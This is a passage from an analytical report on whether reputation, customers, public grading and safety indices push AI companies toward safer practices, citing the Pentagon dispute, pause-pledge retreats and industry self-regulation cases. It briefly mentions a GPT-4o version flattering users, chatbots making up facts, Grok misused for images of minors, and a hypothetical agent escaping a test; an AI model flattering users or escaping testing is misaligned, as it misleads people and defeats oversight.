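OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgave mistakes made in good faith. It added that it was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

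Wiblin thought the reasons OpenAI first gave were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person even though all three meetings took place at the same time. He also mentioned *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the dismissals began with a leak investigation. That would fit OpenAI's account, and a company that suspected three colleagues of sharing secrets might well dismiss them all at once. Only OpenAI and the researchers have the evidence needed to settle the question.

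Wang warned that other employees would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who do not know which conversations it considered improper may avoid legitimate ones. OpenAI could reduce this risk without discussing the three cases, for instance by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

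### Whether responsible employers can pay less

People can respond to a company's reputation when they decide where to apply for work and what pay to accept, even if most never resign in public or sign an open letter. A company that people think is responsible might be able to hire staff for lower pay, which would give it a financial reason to protect that reputation.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, used two online job sites to test whether workers accept lower pay after reading about an employer's social responsibility. In the first experiment, 434 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk stated the lowest payment they would take for a one-minute task. The employer then picked a payment at random and gave the task only to those who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Workers who had read about the company's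 gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8. The difference, about 11 per cent, could be due to chance. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect ratings, who normally asked for more than other workers but gave up most of that difference after reading about the gifts.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry jobs at a real start-up. Some read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44 per cent less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids account for part of the gap, which shrank to around $30 when Burbano removed extreme bids and adjusted for the bidders' characteristics. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, and Burbano could not separate the effect of that phrase.

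For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), the economists Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry firm and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people enquired. Telling them about the firm's socially responsible work raised applications by about a quarter, while raising the hourly wage from $11 to $15 raised them by about a third. The message also attracted faster and more accurate workers. The economists estimate that these better recruits would cover the cost of a $1 million annual programme at any firm with more than 411 such workers, or about $2,400 per worker.

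A company's reputation for safety could also make its staff less careful about their own part in it. Hedblom and colleagues cite an experiment by List and Momeni (2017) in which an employer's social responsibility led some workers to misbehave. Those workers may have felt that the employer's good deeds gave them some leeway.

Neither hiring experiment involved AI researchers or safety. Someone who already earns a very high salary may be more willing than a data-entry worker to give up pay, or may simply accept the highest offer. The results from the start-up are also troubling because bidders lowered their price in response to a stated intention that they could not check. If AI researchers behaved similarly, a company could get much of the recruitment benefit just by describing itself as careful. But researchers are better informed than the bidders, since many have friends at several companies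 and can ask how those companies treat their safety teams.

### Customers and the Pentagon dispute

Customers notice when a chatbot flatters them or makes up facts, but they cannot see whether the company tested it properly for dangers such as helping to make a biological weapon. If they dislike what they hear about a company, they can usually cancel their subscription and switch to a rival within minutes.

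Fortune (2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 it lost its Pentagon contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower to measure the reaction to the deal. US downloads of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose by 37 per cent that Friday and another 51 per cent on Saturday, so they roughly doubled in two days. On Saturday Claude reached the top of Apple's US download chart for the first time, and people deleted ChatGPT about four times as often as the day before. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about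 60 times as large as Claude's. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, which left them only about 2 per cent below the previous week's level.

Claude stayed at the top of the App Store for little more than a week. ChatGPT had regained first place by about 9 March (9to5Mac, *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal*, 2026), and ten days later Claude was third. Claude's downloads still remained high. Ariel (2026), in *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April*, estimates that Claude had 20 million downloads worldwide in April and ChatGPT had 53 million. Claude's share of daily chatbot users in the United States rose from less than 2 per cent to about 10 per cent in the three months to March, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT loses ground as rivals gain share in U.S. chatbot market* (2026).

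The dispute does not explain all of this growth. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's chart on 28 January, according to Lee, and about 42nd in early February, according to the local news site KQ2. It entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) credits most of Claude's success to a better product and to campaigns to get people to install it. Apptopia also found that the share of users who gave up on Claude fell from 55 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in February.

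Improvements to Claude fit the steady rise through February better than the jump on the last weekend, since they are unlikely to have made so many people delete ChatGPT the day after OpenAI's deal. It seems that Claude was already becoming popular and the dispute gave it a large, short boost. Some of the people who arrived that weekend probably stayed, but the published figures don't show how many.

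It is less clear that customers were rewarding safety. In a broad sense they were, because limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are safeguards against harm. But people calling for a boycott of ChatGPT also cited an earlier $25 million donation by Brockman to a group supporting President Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Others admired Anthropic for standing up to the government, including a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI said that the Pentagon had accepted similar limits in its contract with OpenAI, but customers still punished the company, either because they doubted the limits or because it had sided with the Pentagon.

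Anthropic had also weakened its safety policy three days before it lost the contract, by dropping a firm pledge to pause the training of dangerous models. Digiday's *In graphic detail* points out that the public responded to the visible dispute rather than the policy details. Many new users had probably never heard of the pledge. Their enthusiasm therefore gave Anthropic a reason to refuse controversial contracts in public, but little reason to keep promises about testing.

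Partisanship was not the full explanation either. A May 2026 poll reported by Axios (2026) ranked Anthropic 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible companies in America, and Republicans' and Democrats' scores differed by only one point. OpenAI ranked 68th, with a gap of 12 points. A company seen mainly as an opponent of the president would probably have divided the parties more. However, the poll measured general reputation, which also depends on products, prices and what people think of AI.

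Businesses may be more demanding customers, since they can ask for test results or write safety conditions into a contract. Digiday cites payment data showing that 56 per cent of organisations that bought generative AI in March 2026 used Anthropic, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. Most of that year came before the dispute, and the data do not record whether buyers chose Anthropic for safety or performance.

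### A model of media, users and developers

Customers learned about the Pentagon dispute from news coverage. In the game that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues designed, users also get their information about which AI products are safe from news coverage. As before, *G* is what a developer gains when a user adopts its product, *K* is the cost of making the product safe, and *q* is the chance that a news outlet is right. The full game adds payoffs for users, who gain *B* from adopting a safe product and lose *L* from adopting an unsafe one.

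Users can choose between two outlets. Following the one that investigates costs *I*. The other is free but does no investigation, so its advice is no better than a coin toss. The average payoffs are:

| User's strategy | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −*K* | 0 |
| Always adopt | *B* | −*L* | *G* − *K* | *G* |
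| Follow the free outlet | *B*/2 | −*L*/2 | *G*/2 − *K* | *G*/2 |
| Follow the investigative outlet | *qB* − *I* | −(1 − *q*)*L* − *I* | *qG* − *K* | (1 − *q*)*G* |

Developers and users tend to copy others who are doing better than average, so successful strategies spread. A safe developer earns more than an unsafe one only because of users who follow the investigative outlet. If they make up a share *x* of all users, safe development spreads when

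*x*(2*q* − 1)*G* > *K*.

In one of the simulations, where *G* is 0.4, *K* is 0.2 and the outlet is right 90 per cent of the time, more than 62.5 per cent of users have to follow the outlet before developers benefit from choosing safety. Even an excellent investigation therefore has little effect on developers if few people read it.

Users will pay for the outlet only when there is a substantial mix of safe and unsafe products. With *B* at 0.4, *L* at 0.8 and *I* at 0.05, the payoffs imply that following it is the best strategy when about 30 to 88 per cent of developers are safe. Above that range, users do better by adopting everything and saving the cost of the news, and below it by avoiding AI products.

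These thresholds keep the populations cycling between careful and careless development, because users stop checking once most products are safe. But the populations can also collapse into a state where every developer is unsafe and nobody adopts their products. In simulations, they kept cycling when half the developers were safe at the start but collapsed when only 45 per cent were.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, with a somewhat lower cost for safety and a somewhat higher cost for news, and 38.6 per cent of them ended in collapse. In a separate simulation, 100 users and 50 developers occasionally tried a new strategy at random, and the populations could recover from collapse. Cooperation also broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25, which is about 60 per cent of what a developer gains from a user, and when following high-quality news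 cost more than about 0.35.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for advanced AI, most importantly the assumption that an unsafe product harms the person who chose it. A user has a selfish reason to find out whether a chatbot leaks private conversations, but much less reason to pay for news about whether it would help a stranger attack a power grid. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out harm to society as a whole. Even perfectly accurate news about such harm might not change what people buy.

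The model also assumes that outlets make mistakes at random, whereas real ones can be biased for or against the whole industry. Suppose an outlet approves a share *s* of safe products and a share *u* of unsafe ones. A developer whose users all follow the outlet gains (*s* − *u*)*G* by being safe. An outlet that approves every product or none therefore gives developers no incentive to be safe, even if its general opinion of the industry is correct. Coverage of the Pentagon dispute distinguished between companies by which contract they had signed, not by how well they had tested their models.

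Besides adopting a product or doing without, real users can move to a competitor. This could strengthen the incentive, since a careless company would lose customers to a careful one. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and each can watch what the others do and respond.

### The race to the top

Anthropic popularised the idea that companies could compete to be safer, and treats starting such a "race to the top" as part of its mission. The argument is that if one company adopts a safety practice and still sells leading products, its rivals can no longer say that the practice is impossible or ruinous. Their employees ask why they have not adopted it, their customers start to expect it, and a company that refuses begins to look reckless. Once most of the industry has adopted the practice, a legislature can require it without much opposition. The company that goes first has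 to stay competitive, because rivals would feel no pressure to imitate a careful company that was failing.

Safety frameworks are the best example of pressure from rivals. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. State laws requiring them came later. Anthropic's example probably helped both rivals and legislators by showing them what such a document could look like.

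Meta's safety framework, however, came 17 months after Anthropic's, long enough for a company to release several new models. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its own about a week before that meeting. The deadline explains the timing better than competition over reputation does. A rival can also copy a framework without putting the same effort into safety testing.

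Competition pushes companies to fix faults faster when customers can notice them. OpenAI began to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within three days of releasing it, partly because anyone could see the problem and try another chatbot.

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's refusal to sign a contract without limits on military use did not stop the military from getting an advanced model, because OpenAI supplied one. But OpenAI felt it had to say that its own contract contained similar limits. It might not have done so if Anthropic had signed without them. According to critics cited in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, OpenAI's agreement still left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

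### The retreat from promises to pause

The same pressure can lower standards when companies compare themselves with less careful rivals. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop developing or releasing a model if tests showed that the model had passed certain danger thresholds without adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment with a weaker one, under which it would delay a dangerous model as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

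City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes Anthropic's explanation that governments had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had yet to gain traction at the federal level. The company said it had always expected to revise the policy as the field changed, and thought that sticking rigidly to the old one would leave it behind its rivals. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the less careful ones shape the most advanced models, and the careful one loses the position from which it hoped to influence them.

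The strength of Anthropic's reasoning depends on where the danger comes from. If five companies each release a model with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 per cent. If one company pauses, the chance falls to 34 per cent, so the pause reduces the risk even though no other company joins in. But if the danger comes from a capability that criminals could get from any of the five models, withholding one achieves very little. The reasoning is therefore stronger for this sort of misuse than for accidents involving Anthropic's own systems, such as an agent that escapes from a test.

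Critics also object that Anthropic made the promise for this very situation. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while no model is dangerous and no rival is close, so it reassures people only if it holds when keeping it becomes hard. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives". He found Anthropic's case the most striking because the company had talked the most about safety. Reviewers for a public AI safety index also criticised the change. Anthropic could reply that openly dropping a promise is more honest than maintaining one it expects to break.

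Tegmark blamed the companies for the race. He argued that they had spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic had also given the lack of federal regulation as a reason for the change, so both sides agree that a company cannot easily stop alone, but they disagree about who let that happen. By Curi's count, more than 1,000 employees of rival companies signed the 2026 petition on pacing AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development, under which no company would fall behind by being the only one to stop.

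## Public grading and exposure of companies

People who switched to Claude during the Pentagon dispute knew which company had accepted the contract, but not which one tested its models more carefully. Several outside groups now grade AI companies so that customers, staff and officials can compare them, though these grades are only a few years old. Careless companies in other industries have faced public exposure for decades, with results ranging from large improvements to none.

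### Ratings among nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of what followed, explains that the companies agreed to inspections because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against every other plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators also have to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

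INPO describes its current methods in a chapter it wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant. The team watches operators deal with simulated emergencies, scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 5, and tells the company's chief executive the result at a final meeting. According to Rees, INPO also showed the chief executives one another's scores in a closed session. The audience was small, but everyone in it understood the scores and stood to lose from another company's bad score.

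A poor score also affects the plant's insurance rates, because the industry's mutual insurer receives the inspection reports. If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the company's INPO membership.

Nuclear plants have become much safer to work in. According to an earlier INPO report, radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their 1980s levels. But INPO was reporting on its own success. Every American operator also belonged to it, so there were no similar plants outside the scheme to compare. The NRC was also inspecting the plants throughout this period.

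INPO did not prevent every serious lapse. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), which campaigns for stricter nuclear oversight, regards Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio as the worst recent cases of poor safety culture at American plants. In the mid-1990s, Millstone turned out to have many unresolved safety problems, including some with how it refuelled one of its reactors. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO began special reviews of leaks and corrosion the following year.

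INPO keeps individual plants' inspection results from the public. It argues that staff would stop speaking frankly to inspectors if outsiders could use what they said. The public therefore cannot reward a well-run plant or punish a bad one, so the scheme depends on the opinion of other operators and the insurer.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that public exposure changes behaviour comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety law. In 2009, it began issuing press releases about employers that received large penalties, generally $40,000 or more. It did not announce the new rule, but local newspapers often covered the cases.

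*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the $40,000 line as a natural experiment. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. Johnson compared later inspection findings at other workplaces in the same industry near each kind of factory. If publicity is the only important difference between the two groups, it explains why one group improved more.

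After an OSHA press release, nearby employers broke fewer rules and their workers had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In a 2022 talk, Johnson reported that workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved about three quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

The effect was larger in areas with strong local newspapers, and much larger where more workers belonged to unions, which suggests that employers weren't simply learning from the news that OSHA could fine them. Johnson concludes that they were trying to avoid trouble with their own workers, who can make better use of bad publicity if they are organised. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he warned that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect, and suggested studying whether social media could take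 their place.

The 210-inspection figure probably does not apply to AI. OSHA's press releases reached many employers who might otherwise have given little thought to inspections, whereas the few leading AI companies already watch each other closely. The finding about workers is more relevant, because AI researchers are hard to replace and so have some of the bargaining power that unions give factory workers.

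California, by contrast, will leave companies' names out of its summaries of AI safety incidents. The reason is that OSHA's inspectors found the violations themselves, while California depends on companies to report their own incidents, and they might report less if the state published their names.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most people did not distinguish between its companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

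The programme had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but not how much they should cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association. When King and Lenox examined the programme's first years in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

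The study used the public reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirtier than its peers. This adjustment matters because a large pesticide factory may pollute more than a small soap factory even if its managers are more careful.

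Companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies that did not. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some of the analyses suggest they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

King and Lenox are cautious about members' slower improvement, which disappeared when they compared each company only with its own past. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But King and Lenox found no benefit from the programme in either analysis.

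*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways such schemes can fail. Bad companies may join to hide among good ones, members may relax once they have the badge, and companies may enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. All three are possible only if outsiders cannot tell the members apart.

The study itself then became a kind of exposure. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King is describing the influence of his own work, and he and Lenox had already noted in the original paper that the industry was moving towards outside verification.

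### Share prices after environmental violations

Investors can punish a company within minutes of bad news. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, measured how much of that punishment is really about reputation. They studied 478 violations by companies listed on American stock markets between 1980 and 2000. For each one, the reputational penalty is

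fall in market value − (fines + damages + clean-up costs).

Karpoff and colleagues found that companies' share prices fell after violations, but by about as much as the legal costs. If a company's value falls by $100 million and its legal and clean-up bills come to $95 million, for example, only the remaining $5 million can be attributed to a worse reputation. Investors expected the company to pay its bills and then continue much as before.

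Financial fraud is very different from pollution. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that the reputational loss from misleading investors was more than seven times the legal penalties. This is probably because fraud harms people the company needs, such as investors and lenders, who then demand better terms or go elsewhere. Pollution mostly harms neighbours who do no business with the company.

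AI companies can harm their own users or strangers. Leaking users' files could cost a company far more than any fine, but when the victims are strangers, its main financial worry will be legal liability. In those cases, public exposure probably has to be backed by law to give the company enough incentive to prevent the harm.

### Why exposure worked in some industries

| Case | Who checked | Who found out | What they could do | Result |
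|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | Chief executives and an insurer | Press a weak company, raise its premiums or suspend it | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
| OSHA press releases | Government inspectors | Local readers and workers | Complain, organise or leave | Far fewer violations at nearby workplaces |
| Responsible Care | The companies themselves | The trade association | Offer help and apply gentle pressure | No faster improvement than among non-members |
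| Environmental violations | Regulators and courts | Investors | Sell shares | Losses about equal to the legal costs |

Embarrassment alone does not explain the difference between INPO and Responsible Care, because the chemical association also brought executives together and believed that shaming was its most effective tool. But its members graded themselves, so an executive could avoid embarrassment by writing a more favorable report, whereas INPO sent inspectors. INPO also had the backing of a regulator. King and Lenox mention that it twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

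Like nuclear operators, frontier AI companies are few, and one company's troubles can affect the others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. But unlike nuclear operators, AI companies do not insure one another, and they have no common inspectorate to enter their offices and score what it finds. If they created one, competition law might limit how far they could punish a member, as it did in the chemical industry.

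### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies in the United States, China and Europe. The institute says in its summary that competition may reward profits over safety, and that the index counters this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute).

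The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Who has authority to act on a risk | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable systems | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
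| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing how a model is meant to behave | B+ |

The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. It gave the results to seven outside experts in AI and its governance, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, judging it against a fixed standard rather than against its rivals. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

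Every domain therefore counts equally, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each governance indicator would contribute a twenty-fourth of the overall score and each information sharing indicator a sixtieth. But reviewers could weigh them as they liked, which lets an expert ignore a trivial indicator but prevents a company from calculating how much adopting a particular practice would raise its grade.

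Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the report's table shows as a C and its text as a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral scored lowest, and all three failed.

The index has several limitations, most of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges:

- It relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, so a secretive company can look the same as a careless one.
- The institute cannot check companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.
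- Some important practices, such as how well a company protects its models from theft, are too secret to grade.
- Benchmarks and reported incidents miss many of the harms that AI systems already cause.
- Safety culture is hard to document, so it may count for too little.
- The experts' backgrounds affect their judgement, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

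The institute is also not a neutral observer. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether the company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A company could have good reasons to refuse either request. But these are only two of the ten indicators in one domain, so they cannot explain the large gaps between companies.

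### Companies that did not cooperate

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the original edition that xAI had failed to reply.

The four companies that did not answer also had the four lowest scores. They may have lost marks because reviewers had less information, or they may have stayed silent because they had little to report. The index cannot separate these explanations, but both give a company with good practices a reason to answer, while a company that expects to fail anyway has less to gain from answering.

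Mistral objected that the method does not suit companies that release open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can do this if customers use the model through its servers, but it is very hard once they have a copy. Open release also lets outside researchers study a model without permission, but the index has no separate indicator for this benefit.

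But releasing open models does not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither. Z.ai, which also releases open models, scored 0.88 to Mistral's 0.33. The objection might justify a few more marks for Mistral, but probably not a pass.

### A year of grades

Seven companies appeared in both the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions.

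| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.47 | +0.07 |

Six of the seven companies' scores rose, and without xAI the mean would have gone from 1.43 to 1.60. But the institute changed the test during the year. The 2025 edition had 33 indicators, and the 2026 edition added some on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. The panel changed too. If all seven experts had graded everything, replacing one of them with somebody half a grade point more generous would have raised every company's score by 0.07, which is as much as the mean for all seven companies rose.

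The change in grades also depends on which edition the comparison starts from. The institute's December 2025 edition used a test much closer to the latest one. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta got a better letter grade in July. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same, and the other four fell, although OpenAI's fall depends on whether its 2.28 counts as a C or a C+. Companies may have improved in late 2025 and then slipped, or the graders may have become stricter.

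xAI's grade fell by the equivalent of more than half a grade point in every domain, which is too much to blame on one generous or severe reviewer. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and cited reports that people had used the company's chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of minors. Its refusal to answer the survey may also have lowered its grade. In any case, a year of low grades had not led the company to improve.

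### Whether the grades changed anything

An effect of public grading is most likely to show in whistleblowing policies. In summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and the index criticised the others for keeping theirs private. By summer 2026, Anthropic had also published its policy, and Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed some details of their arrangements, partly through the survey.

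The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53, which came into force between the two editions, could also explain the change. Once a company has to write a whistleblowing policy and explain it to its employees, publishing it takes little extra work. The law does not require publication, so the index may still have contributed to companies' decisions to publish.

Reviewers did not always trust companies that had good policies. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it, which they would have missed if they had graded only the document.

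The companies' work on safety frameworks also has several possible causes. Five of the nine companies had published and updated their frameworks by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller versions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Meta, the only company whose grade rose after December, had also reorganised its leadership, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI.

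The index seems to have had little influence on practices that the law does not require, which are a better test of its effect. None of the companies had run experiments to measure how much its flagship model increases people's ability to cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause despite low grades. But these practices are expensive, and the index might still influence cheaper ones.

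Reviewers also worried that companies could use grades for "safety-washing", advertising themselves as safer than their rivals when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Anthropic, for example, can advertise that it ranked first, though its grade was only a C+. If customers and recruits care mainly about rank, the leading company has little reason to improve its grade.

The institute could better test the effect of publicity by using chance, as Johnson did. Each edition recommends several changes to each company. Before publication, the institute could draw up a longer list and choose at random which recommendations to publish and which to hold back until the next edition. If companies adopted the published ones more often, publicity would be the likely cause, since new laws and new managers would affect both groups equally. Ten recommendations for each of nine companies would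 give 90 cases to compare, rather than nine overall scores. The institute would have to publish urgent recommendations immediately and leave them out of the experiment.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

An older set of grades, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023), measures only how much companies disclose about their models. A group led from Stanford University created the index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets, such as revealing where its training data came from, how much computing power it used or how many people use the model. The scores are easier to check than experts' letter grades, but a company can earn a point by disclosing something alarming.

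The first edition, in October 2023, covered ten companies and had a mean score of 37. The second, in May 2024, covered 14 and had a mean of 58. The third, in December 2025, covered 13 and had a mean of 41. IBM came top that time with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14. Six companies appeared in all three:

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
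| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mean | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The rise in scores in 2024 is better evidence that grading has an effect than anything in the AI Safety Index. For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed information on an average of about 17 indicators for the first time. Companies compiled these reports for the index, so a new law or a change of management is an unlikely explanation. Amazon and AI21 Labs, which had two of the three lowest scores in 2023, improved the most. Their low scores may have embarrassed them, but they also had more easy points left to gain.

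Most of that progress did not last. Scores fell in 2025 partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added secretive companies such as xAI. But the six companies in the table also fell by 11 points on average, and Meta lost almost half its score, dropping from first place among the six to last. Meta's grade in the AI Safety Index nevertheless rose between summer 2025 and summer 2026, so a company can improve its reputation for safety while telling the public less about how it builds its models.

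The researchers suggest that the largest developers have settled in the middle of the ranking because a very low score would embarrass them but a high one would bring them little benefit. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers can ask detailed questions before they buy, so these companies have a commercial reason to prepare the answers.

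## Competition for status and excess effort

A company can raise its transparency score without lowering anyone else's, but it can only move up the ranking if another company moves down. Similarly, a manager can praise every evaluator who tests carefully, but only one can be the most respected in the company. Because rank is scarce, people may work hard to gain or defend it without making anything safer.

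Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, measure a person's status as the number of people ranked below them minus the number ranked above. In a team of four with no ties, the members' scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to zero however hard the four work.

### Four evaluators and one title

Suppose a company plans to name one of four equally able evaluators as its leading expert on dangerous flaws. Each would give up 100 hours of free time for the title. The chance of winning equals a person's share of all the extra work, so somebody who puts in 30 of 100 extra hours has a 30 per cent chance. If an evaluator works *x* extra hours and the other three work *Y* between them, the evaluator's expected gain is

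100*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

Another hour pays as long as it raises the value of the evaluator's chances by more than an hour. That stops being true when

100*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1.

Because the four are alike, *Y* is 3*x*, and each spends 18.75 hours. Together they spend 75 hours competing for a title worth 100 hours. Each has a 25 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 25 hours, so each comes out only 6.25 hours ahead on average.

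If they all agreed to do nothing extra and drew lots, each would have the same 25 per cent chance and keep the 18.75 hours. But the agreement would not last, because anyone who worked a single extra hour would be certain to win. The total waste grows with the number of rivals, from 50 hours with two people to 90 with ten.

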